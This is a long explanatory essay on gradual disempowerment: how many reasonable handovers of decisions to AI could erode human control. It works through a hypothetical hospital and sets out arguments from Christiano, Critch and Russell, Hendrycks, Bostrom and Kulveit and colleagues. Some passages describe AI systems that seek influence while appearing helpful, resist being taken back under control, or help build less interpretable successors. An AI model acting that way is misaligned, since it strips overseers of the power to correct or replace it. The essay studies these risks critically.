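# Gradual loss of human control through delegation to machines that lack a notion of meaning or flourishing

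## The argument and its terms

Gradual loss of human control is a hypothesised process in which humanity loses the power to steer its own future without a war, a coup or a machine rebellion. People and institutions would hand consequential decisions (those that materially affect people's lives or an institution's direction) to increasingly capable AI systems, one at a time and usually for a good reason. Researchers mostly discuss this as gradual disempowerment, the erosion of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps. One version of the argument adds that these systems would pursue what somebody can specify and measure, and that flourishing, meaning a life or community going well as a whole, would no longer be a goal.

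An imaginary hospital receives more referral letters from family doctors than its specialists can read. The managers buy software that sorts the letters by urgency, and specialists still read every one. After a year the software also recommends an appointment, a test, or a letter back to the family doctor for each patient. The specialists nearly always agree, so the managers let each recommendation take effect after two days unless a specialist objects. Specialists rarely object, and some of their objections are mistaken. In the fourth year the managers drop the objection step so that specialists can spend that time with patients, which leaves the software to decide alone.

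Nobody in this story was lazy or reckless, and waiting times fell at every step. But the managers judge the software by waiting times, which don't show that one man still waiting with a bad knee, not urgent on any score, has stopped leaving his flat.

Each step is a delegation, or handover: letting a machine make or shape a decision that a person or a human institution used to make. (The sorting already counts, since the order of reading shapes who gets seen first.) The argument generalises from such steps, and it has four premises:

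1. Each handover is reasonable for whoever makes it.
2. Handovers accumulate and become hard to undo.
3. The systems pursue what somebody has specified or rewarded, which leaves out or distorts meaning, beauty and flourishing.
4. People therefore lose the power to set the direction of their societies.

Premise 4 is the conclusion, but it needs separate evidence because things could still go well even if the other three premises are true. The argument also needs both premise 2 and premise 3. If handovers were easy to undo, a neglected value would be a minor problem that someone would fix when the contract came up for renewal. If the machines did pursue flourishing, people might still lose control, but the machines would look after them well, so the objection would be a different one.

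Researchers disagree about how closely the steps in the argument are connected. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) presents each step as following almost necessarily from the last: delegation erodes human ability, people without that ability cannot contest decisions, and this locks in the loss. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more cautious. They accept that individually reasonable delegations could add up to disempowerment, but they want a separate argument for each step, because people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The cautious version seems right, since people have long delegated to accountants and central banks without losing the ability to change the terms.

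The argument also leaves out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the leading gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and so depict societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the hospital, the specialists might strike at the third step, or a journalist might find the man with the knee. Such resistance doesn't always succeed, but leaving it out makes premise 2 look stronger than it is.

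### How this differs from an AI takeover

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, which is more familiar, a capable system with aims of its own deceives or overpowers the people in charge. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop checking because they trust the systems and nobody requires them to check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds competitive pressure as a cause. The hospital is a passive case because its software did exactly what the contract required, without lying or resisting a shutdown.

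A common definition of loss of control fits the hospital badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and it lists risks to human autonomy separately. The definition fits badly because the hospital's director could cancel the licence tomorrow, but she sees no reason to, or she has nobody left to read the letters.

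The difference matters for estimates of risk too. Sienicki and Sienicki let $C$ stand for a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and $E$ for a permanent existential outcome: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Then

$$P(E) = P(E \cap C) + P(E \cap C^c)$$

where $C^c$ means that no such catastrophe happens. Gradual disempowerment can sit entirely in the last term. Anyone who estimates existential risk by counting catastrophes alone has set that term to zero, perhaps without noticing.

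Research has concentrated on active loss of control, as the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged in 2025. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers only active loss. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade loss-of-control scenarios by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt, but they leave out human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. The literature therefore deals largely with machines that evade oversight, which has little bearing on whether a hospital can take back decisions it has delegated to machines.

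The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people who start a machine that runs too fast to interrupt should make sure "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want. His examples were a bottle factory that maximises output until unsold bottles bankrupt its owner, and a machine that learns from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival. He added that human criticism of a machine may come too late to be useful. In 2019, Paul Christiano extended the concern to whole societies whose machines optimise for what can be measured, and in 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment".

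### What it means to be in control

Much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion. Winning the lottery doesn't count because nobody can do it reliably, and making the sun rise doesn't count because it would rise anyway. Commanding a machine is not part of the definition. The hospital has control if it can decide what it wants for its patients and then bring that about, which on this account has four requirements.

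The hospital must be able to set goals and change them later. Suppose the board decides in the fifth year to give priority to patients who live alone. In the first year, it could have made this change by sending the specialists a memo. Now the supplier explains that the software has no field for living alone and that retraining it will cost more than the board can spend. Chin and colleagues call this the calcification of goals, in which an expensive system keeps serving its original purposes because changing them costs too much.

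It also needs a working control loop, which runs from sensing to decision-making to intervention and back to sensing. The board still sees the monthly waiting times. But patients whom the software turns away never join the waiting list, so the figures improve even when it turns away the wrong people. Wiener compared this kind of failure to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with working muscles may be unable to stand because he cannot sense the position of his body.

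Then there is capacity, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety: a system must be able to answer whatever disturbances its surroundings produce. What counts is the capacity it will actually use. In the third year the hospital still employs people able to overrule the software, but they have few hours for it. A few years later some have retired and their successors have never sorted a referral. This is deskilling, the loss of an ability through letting a machine exercise it, and a new disease or a long outage would expose it. The exposure is worse if other hospitals bought similar software, because they will then make the same mistakes at the same time. (Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the enterprise market for access to language models by late 2025.)

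Finally, the subgoals have to serve the goals above them. The hospital wanted patients to get better, and it used short waits as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that goal. Chin and colleagues cite the American bank Wells Fargo, which was accused of rewarding staff so heavily for opening additional accounts that they set up fake ones.

The definition allows control of one goal without control of another. Chin and colleagues write it as a function $f(g, s)$ that returns "yes" when a system $s$ can reliably achieve a plausible goal $g$. For the hospital, the function may return "yes" for waiting times and "no" for care. It also matters whose control is being assessed, since the managers may be getting what they want while the patients are not.

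Handing something over can also increase control. A shepherd with a dog doesn't direct each sheep but can move the whole flock. The hospital's first step probably increased control too, because the software put the sickest patients' letters on top and the specialists spent their time on those patients. The number of handovers is therefore a poor measure of how much control people have lost.

The definition is very broad. Under it, people lose some control whenever they miss a train, as Chin and colleagues readily accept, and nobody else has to gain the control they lose. The definition is also neutral about whether goals are good, so a society could be firmly in control and choose something ugly. It is useful for tracing how people lose control, but it doesn't by itself identify which losses should worry anyone. That depends on how high up the hierarchy of goals the loss reaches and whether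 people can reverse it.

### When a loss counts as permanent

Premise 4 concerns human agency, meaning people's practical ability to shape, contest and revise the decisions that govern their lives. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this does not require anyone to supervise every action or understand every component. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion, includes the delegation of key decisions in its definition of lost agency. It seems better to separate delegation from loss of agency, since the hospital's first handover did not significantly reduce anyone's agency.

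For a loss of agency to be permanent, on Sienicki and Sienicki's test, people must have lost meaningful influence and must also have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Formal authority may survive all this, and the board may go on meeting every month. They use two quantities to keep the present state apart from the prospects. $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, between 0 and 1, stands for how much effective influence people have at time $t$. The other is a probability:

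$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^c \mid F)$$

$Q$ is the chance of avoiding permanent loss, given some hazardous process $F$. Neither $H$ nor $Q$ has a calibrated scale, but the distinction is useful. A country under emergency rule for a year has a low $H$ and may have a high $Q$. The hospital in its third year is closer to the reverse, because specialists can still object but the skill their objections depend on is declining.

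Some handovers are reversible. The payments company Klarna gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant that handled a reported 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Quality then fell, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Chin and colleagues present this as an example of lost capacity, but it is equally an example of regaining it, which was possible because there were still people to hire. If no hospital anywhere trained doctors to judge referrals, returning that work to doctors would take years of training.

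Even that need not be permanent, since people can relearn a skill. Official definitions disagree about whether loss of control has to be irreversible. Stix and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply irreversibility, while the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Premise 2 requires only that handovers be hard to undo, which is much easier to support than permanence. A loss of control that lasted for several generations would be bad enough.

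### Three readings of "without a notion of flourishing"

Premise 3 is that machines will leave out or distort flourishing, which includes more than pleasure or satisfied preferences. This could happen in at least three ways, which need different remedies.

- *No concept.* The machine cannot represent what is missing. A risk score built from age, diagnosis and blood results has no place for the fact that a man has stopped leaving his flat. Chin and colleagues note that human employees fill the gaps in their instructions with tacit knowledge, such as "don't embarrass the company", which AI systems may lack. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly supplied as a rhyme. (None of the seven people in the approval process flagged the historical problem either.)
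- *No motive.* The machine has the concept, but its choices do not depend on it. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery driver whose employer counts a parcel as delivered once he scans it at the right address. He scans every parcel and keeps them all. He knows perfectly well what a delivery is.
- *Wrong reward.* The machine has the concept and gives it weight, but the institution using it rewards something else. If the hospital's software moved the man with the knee up the list and the waiting times got worse, the managers would adjust it or buy a competitor's product.

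The usual phrasing, that machines lack a notion of flourishing, suggests the no-concept reading. That reading is plainly true of a risk score but much less obviously true of a language model that can discuss Aristotle at length. Better training data might fix a missing concept, and a missing motive is a problem for AI alignment, the work of getting systems to pursue what people intend. Neither better data nor alignment work helps if the reward is wrong, because the fault then lies with what the institution rewards. Premise 3 holds if any one of the three readings is true. This makes it harder to refute, but it also lets a defender who loses on one reading switch to another.

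### Which evidence bears on which premise

Premise 1 is the easiest to check. Records of real use show what people delegate, and experiments can test whether they benefit from it. Testing premise 2 requires studies that follow institutions for years, preferably including some that tried to take back a decision they had delegated. Experiments on people can detect deskilling, but usually over short periods. Models of competition can show why reversal might be costly, but not that it is.

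Tests of AI systems bear on the no-concept and no-motive readings of premise 3, and institutional cases bear on the wrong-reward reading. Mathematical models describe what happens when a goal omits something, whatever the reason for the omission.

Premise 4 has no direct evidence, because no society has gone through the whole sequence. It rests on theory and on surveys of what people expect. Records of individual conversations with AI come closest to observation, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses them to study situational disempowerment, in which a person in a particular situation ends up with false beliefs, adopts value judgements that aren't their own, or acts against their own values. The paper treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural.

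## Why one handover leads to the next

The managers of the imaginary hospital could have stopped after any step. If premises 1 and 2 are true, institutions like theirs usually won't stop, and stopping will become harder the longer they wait. The theoretical argument for this is that trial and error works best on goals that somebody can score, and that organisations that delegate to machines may outgrow the ones that don't.

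### From patching proxies to delegating the patching

Part I of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins with the example of a voter called Bob. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because success can't be measured quickly and the helper has to understand the question as well as collect data. Christiano draws a similar contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. A police force can lower the reported figure by catching burglars or by making burglary tedious to report, and it will find both methods by trial and error.

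Institutions pursued measurable goals long before computers existed. Christiano claims that machine learning widens the gap between progress on these goals and progress on goals that are hard to measure, because a machine can search through far more strategies than an institution could try, and searching helps most when results can be scored.

Institutions would respond by building proxies for what they want. As optimisation gets stronger, the proxies diverge from the goals. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. People notice, improve the proxy and forbid the worst ways of gaming it, and this works for a while.

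Suppose the hospital's managers do hear about the man with the bad knee. They start measuring the share of patients who report six months later that they can get about as they need to. The software improves that figure too, partly by steering the patients least likely to recover to other hospitals, so the managers add a rule against that. By the tenth patch, nobody on the staff can follow how the rules interact, and the managers buy a second system to find and fix faults in the first. The second system also needs a score, and they choose complaints per thousand patients.

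That handover, the purchase, matters most in Christiano's argument. Correcting the proxies has become too complex for human reasoning, so that is also done by trial and error, using some measurable objective, perhaps over a longer period. Large attempts at reform then meet resistance from many systems, each optimising for something simple. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would really get richer for a while, well-informed observers would disagree about whether the situation was good, and a country that slowed down sharply would fall behind economically and militarily.

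Christiano describes this as what happens if researchers fail to solve alignment. If the hospital's new system tried to find out whether patients were better off, putting it in charge of the patching might be an excellent idea, though it might still go badly if the managers had come to want only good figures. Christiano also asserts, with little argument, that the patching will become too hard for people. Legislators have been closing tax loopholes for centuries while accountants find new ones, and neither side has won for good. It's unclear why patching proxies for machines must end differently, unless the machines find loopholes much faster than people can close them.

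### Firms that prefer to deal with each other

Nothing described so far prevents an institution that sees the problem from stopping, but competition might. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of risks from AI to whole societies, includes a fictional story about a "production web".

The story starts with software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Managers find that it can also direct their staff, and variants spread through nearly every industry and sometimes replace chief executives. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job more cheaply than people. Prices fall, the average quality of life rises in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Some companies insist on keeping human workers, but they can't match their competitors' prices, and almost all either automate fully or close.

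Critch and Russell find two competitive pressures in the story. Firms automate internally to operate faster, and they then choose other automated firms as trading partners because those deals close faster. This choice of partners adds to the ordinary economic reasons to automate, because a firm with people in its purchasing department pays their wages and also loses business with suppliers who don't want to wait for a person to sign.

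Eventually a group of automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply all its own needs. The group can run without human workers or customers, so it has no commercial reason to look after people. Auditors find no records that a human could follow, and the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on these companies for their basic needs.

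Ownership is the weak point in this story. A company that sells only to other companies still has shareholders, who will want dividends to spend on houses and holidays, and their spending is human demand. For the companies to operate without any human demand, the owners must lose the power to take money out. Critch and Russell allow for this by giving the companies objectives that nobody wrote down, a blend of profit, size, market share and status that the software inferred from the behaviour of human executives. But the story works only if shareholders fail to keep their legal rights, which they would have a strong interest in keeping while they still received real dividends.

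### An illustration with market shares

Some invented numbers show how competition could remove human review even if no firm ever decided to abandon it. Suppose that firms which keep human review start with 90% of a market, so that the odds in their favour are 9 to 1. Firms without review grow slightly faster, and each year the odds shrink by a factor of $1+s$. If $x_t$ is the reviewing firms' share after $t$ years, then

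$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} = \frac{9}{(1+s)^t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_t = \frac{9}{9+(1+s)^t}.$$

| Yearly advantage $s$ | Share after 25 years | Share after 50 years | Share falls to half after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | never |
| 1% | 88% | 85% | about 221 years |
| 3% | 81% | 67% | about 74 years |
| 10% | 45% | 7% | about 23 years |

The outcome depends on $s$, a net figure that counts both the time and wages review takes and the mistakes it catches. If customers pay extra for reviewed work, or courts make careless firms pay for the damage, $s$ could be zero or negative, and the reviewing firms would then keep their market share or take over the market. So competition erodes review only where its costs to a firm exceed its benefits to that firm. That seems likely when the mistakes harm strangers, and much less likely when they harm customers.

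A rule that makes every firm pay for review sets $s$ to zero, because no firm can then grow faster by skipping it. A charge on unreviewed work, equal to what a firm saves by skipping review, has the same effect on growth and leaves the reviewing firms at 90%. Firms operate a little more slowly and customers probably pay a little more, but no firm falls behind a rival by keeping its reviewers. The rule must cover everyone who competes, so a country that binds its own firms while importing freely from elsewhere has not set $s$ to zero.

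The timing of the charge also matters. With $s$ at 10%, the reviewing firms' share falls to 57% after 20 years, and a charge introduced then only holds it there. To raise the share back to 90%, the government would have to favour reviewed work for many years or order the other firms to hire reviewers, who might by then be hard to find.

### Why going back costs more later

The table assumes that $s$ never changes, but several things could push it up as delegation spreads.

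The most obvious reason is the loss of skills. When few firms employ reviewers, few people train for the work, and those who remain get less practice, so each review costs more and catches less. Speed adds to this, because a review that takes an afternoon matters little when contracts take a month, but is crippling when rivals close theirs in seconds. The work also becomes more complex, since a reviewer who once had to understand one decision now has to understand how it interacts with those of a dozen other systems. The preference for automated partners that Critch and Russell describe adds further pressure, because the penalty for being slow grows with the number of fast firms to trade with. If $s$ were 3% for the first 25 years and 10% for the next 25, the reviewing firms would end with about 28% of the market, compared with 67% if $s$ had stayed at 3%.

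Firms may also drop their checks because the checks find nothing. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects overseers to examine AI outputs carefully at first, and companies to remove the oversight after months or years without a correction. Trusting a clean record is reasonable up to a point. If a reviewer examines 1,000 independent decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 0.3%. But the record doesn't show how bad a rare error would be, and the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. The hospital's specialists could have checked referrals for years without seeing the new disease that the software misreads.

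In a 2021 interview, Daniel Filan asked Christiano why people couldn't take the work back. Christiano answered that nobody would have a comparably efficient alternative, so anyone who opted out alone would be at a disadvantage. People may also be unsure whether things are going badly. By the time they are sure, the machines may have taken over the means by which people could have chosen to delegate to someone else, and may be able to stop them.

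Dependence can trap people even if nothing resists them. Critch and Russell compare it to certain ants that feed on acacia trees and lose the ability to digest anything else, so they have to protect the trees. They also describe the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, but people stepped in and reversed the damage. The trading was far too fast for anyone to supervise as it happened, but the people who repaired the damage still understood the market. So speed alone doesn't make a handover irreversible, and losing the people who could do the repair seems more serious.

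Most of these mechanisms make it hard, but not impossible, for people to take back control, and premise 2 requires no more than that. A machine that actively prevented people from taking back control would make the loss much closer to permanent, but the loss would then no longer be passive. Christiano's Part II describes that transition. Systems that seek influence would behave helpfully for as long as this gained them influence, so the early stages would look much the same as in Part I.

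### What competition would preserve if nobody chose

Competition might remove more than human review. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considered what competition might leave in the very long run if nobody controlled it. Both of his scenarios involve "uploads", computer emulations of scanned human brains that can copy themselves and compete for work.

In one scenario, uploads outsource the functions of their own minds one at a time. An upload stops doing arithmetic because it can buy time on a specialist module, and later it stops making personal decisions because an executive module can scan its goals and manage its assets to suit them. Uploads that prefer to do things for themselves are less efficient, and rivals that outsource gradually displace them. Modules from different minds end up combined in whatever way is most productive, and perhaps none of these combinations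 is conscious. The result would then be a rich and complex society with nobody in it whose welfare matters, even though each purchase that led to it was sensible.

In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work. Humour, love, art, sport and conversation have disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete. People enjoy these things because enjoying them was useful to their ancestors, and Bostrom sees no good reason to assume it will stay useful.

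An optimist could reply that evolution, a highly competitive process, produced dancing and poetry. They may have evolved because they work as signals. A peacock's tail is good evidence of health because a sick peacock can't sustain one, and wit or musical skill may be similar. Bostrom doubts that their use as signals would protect them. Uploads that copy themselves don't need to attract mates, an auditor could verify a quality using fewer resources than a display would, and some displays, such as macho posturing that ends in gang violence, add nothing good to the world anyway.

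Bostrom presents the scenarios as possibilities, mainly to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good. They depend on some large assumptions. The empty society could exist only if a mind can be highly capable without being conscious, and nobody knows whether that is possible. The society of joyless workers doesn't need that assumption, so it is perhaps the more worrying of the two.

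The essay also separates two meanings of "outcompeted". People who care about love and art might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive in the same numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. The second outcome is a form of relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Bostrom counts it as a disaster too, because the resources could have supported many more good lives. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive may find it tolerable if their property stays safe.

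Bostrom discusses remedies that would set $s$ to zero or below, either by banning outsourcing or, more cheaply, by taxing it and subsidising the kinds of life that people value. Any competitor outside the scheme would gain on those inside it, so Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. This remedy is alarming because a power able to suppress every harmful competitor could also suppress the harmless ones.

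Preventing the losses that people face sooner may not require a world government. Two firms that both regret dropping human review should welcome a rule that requires it. Agreement is much harder to reach with a competitor that wants growth for its own sake, because any limit on growth limits the only thing it values.

### Selection among machines, or domestication

Hendrycks applies evolutionary reasoning to AI systems. Natural selection needs variation, some retention of traits across generations, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers build many different ones, copy the features that succeed and drop the rest. A system told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so Hendrycks expects the less constrained system to do better on average and spread. Developers who build well-behaved systems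 would not prevent this, because less scrupulous developers would outcompete them.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems will tend to be "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the word for traits that expand AI influence at people's expense, with or without malice. One of its examples is a system that helps engineers build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder for humans to interpret.

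In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks's three conditions are too weak to support this conclusion, because dog breeding also satisfies them. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, so many breeds have evolved to be meeker and more obedient. A species is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction, and people likewise decide which AI systems to develop, copy and withdraw. Blind selection favours selfishness because only survival and reproduction count, whereas breeders can select for whatever traits they want.

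Economic competition need not change this. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines and manufacturers competed hard, because passengers wanted safety and regulators insisted on it. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics predicted that commercial pressure would erode its standards. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than either, since it has many more uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders guided selection for thousands of years without understanding genes.

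They accept part of Hendrycks's argument. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for resources, they would have "gone feral", and dangerous selfishness could well evolve. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", because an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

The reply works well against the claim that market competition will by itself give machines an instinct for power. It is a much weaker answer to premise 2, which doesn't require selfish machines. The hospital's software is domesticated, since the managers selected it for short waiting times and would have replaced it if it had failed to deliver them. The man with the bad knee is at home because that selection worked. Aviation may be a misleadingly easy case, because plane crashes are obvious and widely reported, so passengers and regulators can select against them. Nobody counts the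 referrals that should have led to an appointment and didn't. Domestication also requires humans to do the selecting. If companies let machines choose which systems to buy and retire, the selection may still follow a plan, but people will no longer set its criteria.

### What is new about delegating to machines

People have always delegated to experts, companies and officials with aims of their own, often with poor results. Christiano concedes that the early stages of Part I would look much like corporate lobbying, and that people could reasonably disagree about whether the machines' implicit purposes were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. So the argument needs a reason why delegating to machines would make this familiar problem so much worse.

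History gives some reason to doubt that it will. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for optimisation in the late 1940s, used it to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. In general, people have tried new methods of calculation on all kinds of problems, noticed where they failed, and kept them for the problems they could solve. But Dantzig's algorithm only made recommendations, which he could check before following them. A system that acts on its own conclusions, and makes less obvious errors, gives people much less chance to notice when it fails. Defenders of Christiano's argument see an early example in social media feeds that maximise clicks, which changed what people read before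 anyone had agreed that this was a good idea.

One reason to focus on measurability is that better models should overcome most of machine learning's other weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data. An institution that rewards only what it can measure, however, will go on doing so no matter how good the model is. This reasoning seems right, although it moves the fault from the machine to the institution. A developer can also train a model on people's judgements of its answers, which lets it pursue goals that nobody could write as a formula. Those judgements are then a proxy for the goal, and they will be a better proxy in some areas than in others.

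The economist Robin Hanson made a more general objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists have extensively studied what happens when a principal hires an agent whose knowledge and actions the principal can't fully observe. The agent can often use this advantage to earn extra income, and the principal gets less than a perfect agent would have delivered. Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in line with the activity. If delegation produces value $V$ and loses $L$ to agency problems, doubling it produces $2V - 2L$, which leaves the principal better off whenever $V$ is greater than $L$. For Christiano's scenario to happen, the losses would have to grow so much faster than the gains that people end up worse off than before. According to Hanson, nothing in the literature suggests that smarter agents cause this. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational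 agents, and the losses in them are still modest. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom and would probably do better with more capable ones.

Edward V became king of England in 1483, aged twelve, and the uncle who governed as his protector took the throne within three months. A stupider uncle might have been just as disloyal, so this doesn't refute Hanson, but it does show two things the economic models usually assume: that somebody will enforce the contract, and that the principal knows at least roughly what the agent could do. A rich child today has courts, auditors and rival advisers, most of whom don't answer to the person managing the money.

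Christiano told Filan that comparing a misaligned AI system to a bad employee is "not that bad", but he stressed that in a world where machines do nearly all the important thinking, there might be ten bad employees for every human being. He too imagined a very rich person, whose instructions have no effect and who can never find out whom to hold responsible. Some of the factors on Hanson's own list support his concern. Agents are harder to manage when they can coordinate easily and when other agents can't see what they are doing, and both could be true of many copies of one model. Agents are easier to manage when they are less unique, as copies are, but that helps only if the principal can find a replacement without the same fault.

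Existing remedies may therefore solve much of the problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that the economic theory of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency already provide robust frameworks for many of the challenges that AI agents create. Hanson's comparison is strongest where people still apply those remedies. A hospital that delegates triage to software but is still checked by human inspectors is in roughly the same position as one that hires a contractor. If the inspectors and the court that hears patients' complaints then adopt similar software, the people who would have caught a bad contractor are no longer there.

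## Why institutions that no longer need people might stop serving them

The hospital's managers answer to its funders, who usually have reasons to want patients treated. Suppose the man with the bad knee drives a bus. While he is off work, he pays no income tax and the bus company is short of a driver. He can also still vote at the next election. Even a minister who cared nothing about him would have some reason to shorten his wait. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen to such reasons if machines drove the buses and generated most of the tax revenue.

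Their paper, which also appeared in a conference version as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), makes six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and governments now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
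3. If they need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where they already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. They affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several drift away from human interests together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

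Claim 4 applies the wrong-reward reading of premise 3 to whole societies. Claim 2's distinction between explicit control and implicit alignment is more original. Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. A dictator who has abolished elections still needs people to staff the police, so he can't treat everybody badly. Explicit control and implicit alignment overlap, since a strike is deliberate but works only if the employer needs the strikers.

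Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The lack of examples also makes it hard to test whether institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed. States that live on oil revenue are the closest example, since their rulers need less from taxpayers, but even they have needed human soldiers and officials.

The argument applies even if machines always obey people. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if developers learn to make AI systems do what their users want.

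### What the economy, culture and the state need from people

People earn wages by producing things and spend them on what they want, which gives firms a reason to produce more of it. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US output and payments for labour at about 60%. Earlier machines, such as the calculator, took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. Machines that can do the rest as well would take away people's wages, and with them the spending that gives firms a reason to produce what people want.

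This change is harder to notice because wages may rise first. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so years of rising pay would be poor evidence that workers are safe. The change is also harder to reverse because people may stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over. A student who thinks software will be judging referrals by the time she qualifies has little reason to learn to judge them, and the hospital has little reason to pay for her training. The skill could then disappear before the software is good enough to replace it.

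Relative disempowerment in the economy could look like a boom. People might live comfortably on dividends or a state income while their share of economic decisions shrank, until almost all activity went into building computers and running calculations that serve no human purpose. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and suppliers of food and housing lose their customers, though entertainment might still be nearly free. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models only this harsher form, in which displaced workers can no longer afford to survive.

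Culture has always needed people to repeat its ideas, habits and stories, which has limited how harmful these could become. A religion that forbids its members to have children, as the Shakers did, must keep finding converts or die out, and a belief that ruined every community that held it would run out of believers. Machines that write, recommend and learn from text could remove this limit.

Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in models from other companies. The harm was small, and these models might have produced a similar character even without text about Sydney in their training data,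 because they were trained on similar human writing.

Kulveit and colleagues use the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole could become marginal in the same way while staying lively. Under absolute disempowerment, machines would make culture mainly for one another, and an ideology hostile to people could spread without many human followers.

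The state has needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed rulers to build more responsive institutions, and they explain mass schooling partly in the same way. The tax side has a simple formula, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, take from the economists Korinek and Lockwood:

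$$\max \frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, and $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity measuring how the amount of taxable work responds to tax. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 (an illustrative value), a government can raise at most about 46% of GDP from labour when $\alpha$ is 0.4, and less than 10% when $\alpha$ is 0.9. At the higher value of $\alpha$, the health of a worker like the bus driver has little effect on government revenue.

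Soldiers and police officers also limit what rulers can do, because they can refuse orders. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. An automated force might carry out such an order, and good enough surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it started.

A relatively disempowered public might enjoy less crime and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. Under absolute disempowerment, the law would become too complex for anyone to follow without a machine, and governments would treat human involvement as a security risk. The account of the state seems the strongest of the three because it relies least on speculation about machines' goals.

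### Why repairing one system can weaken another

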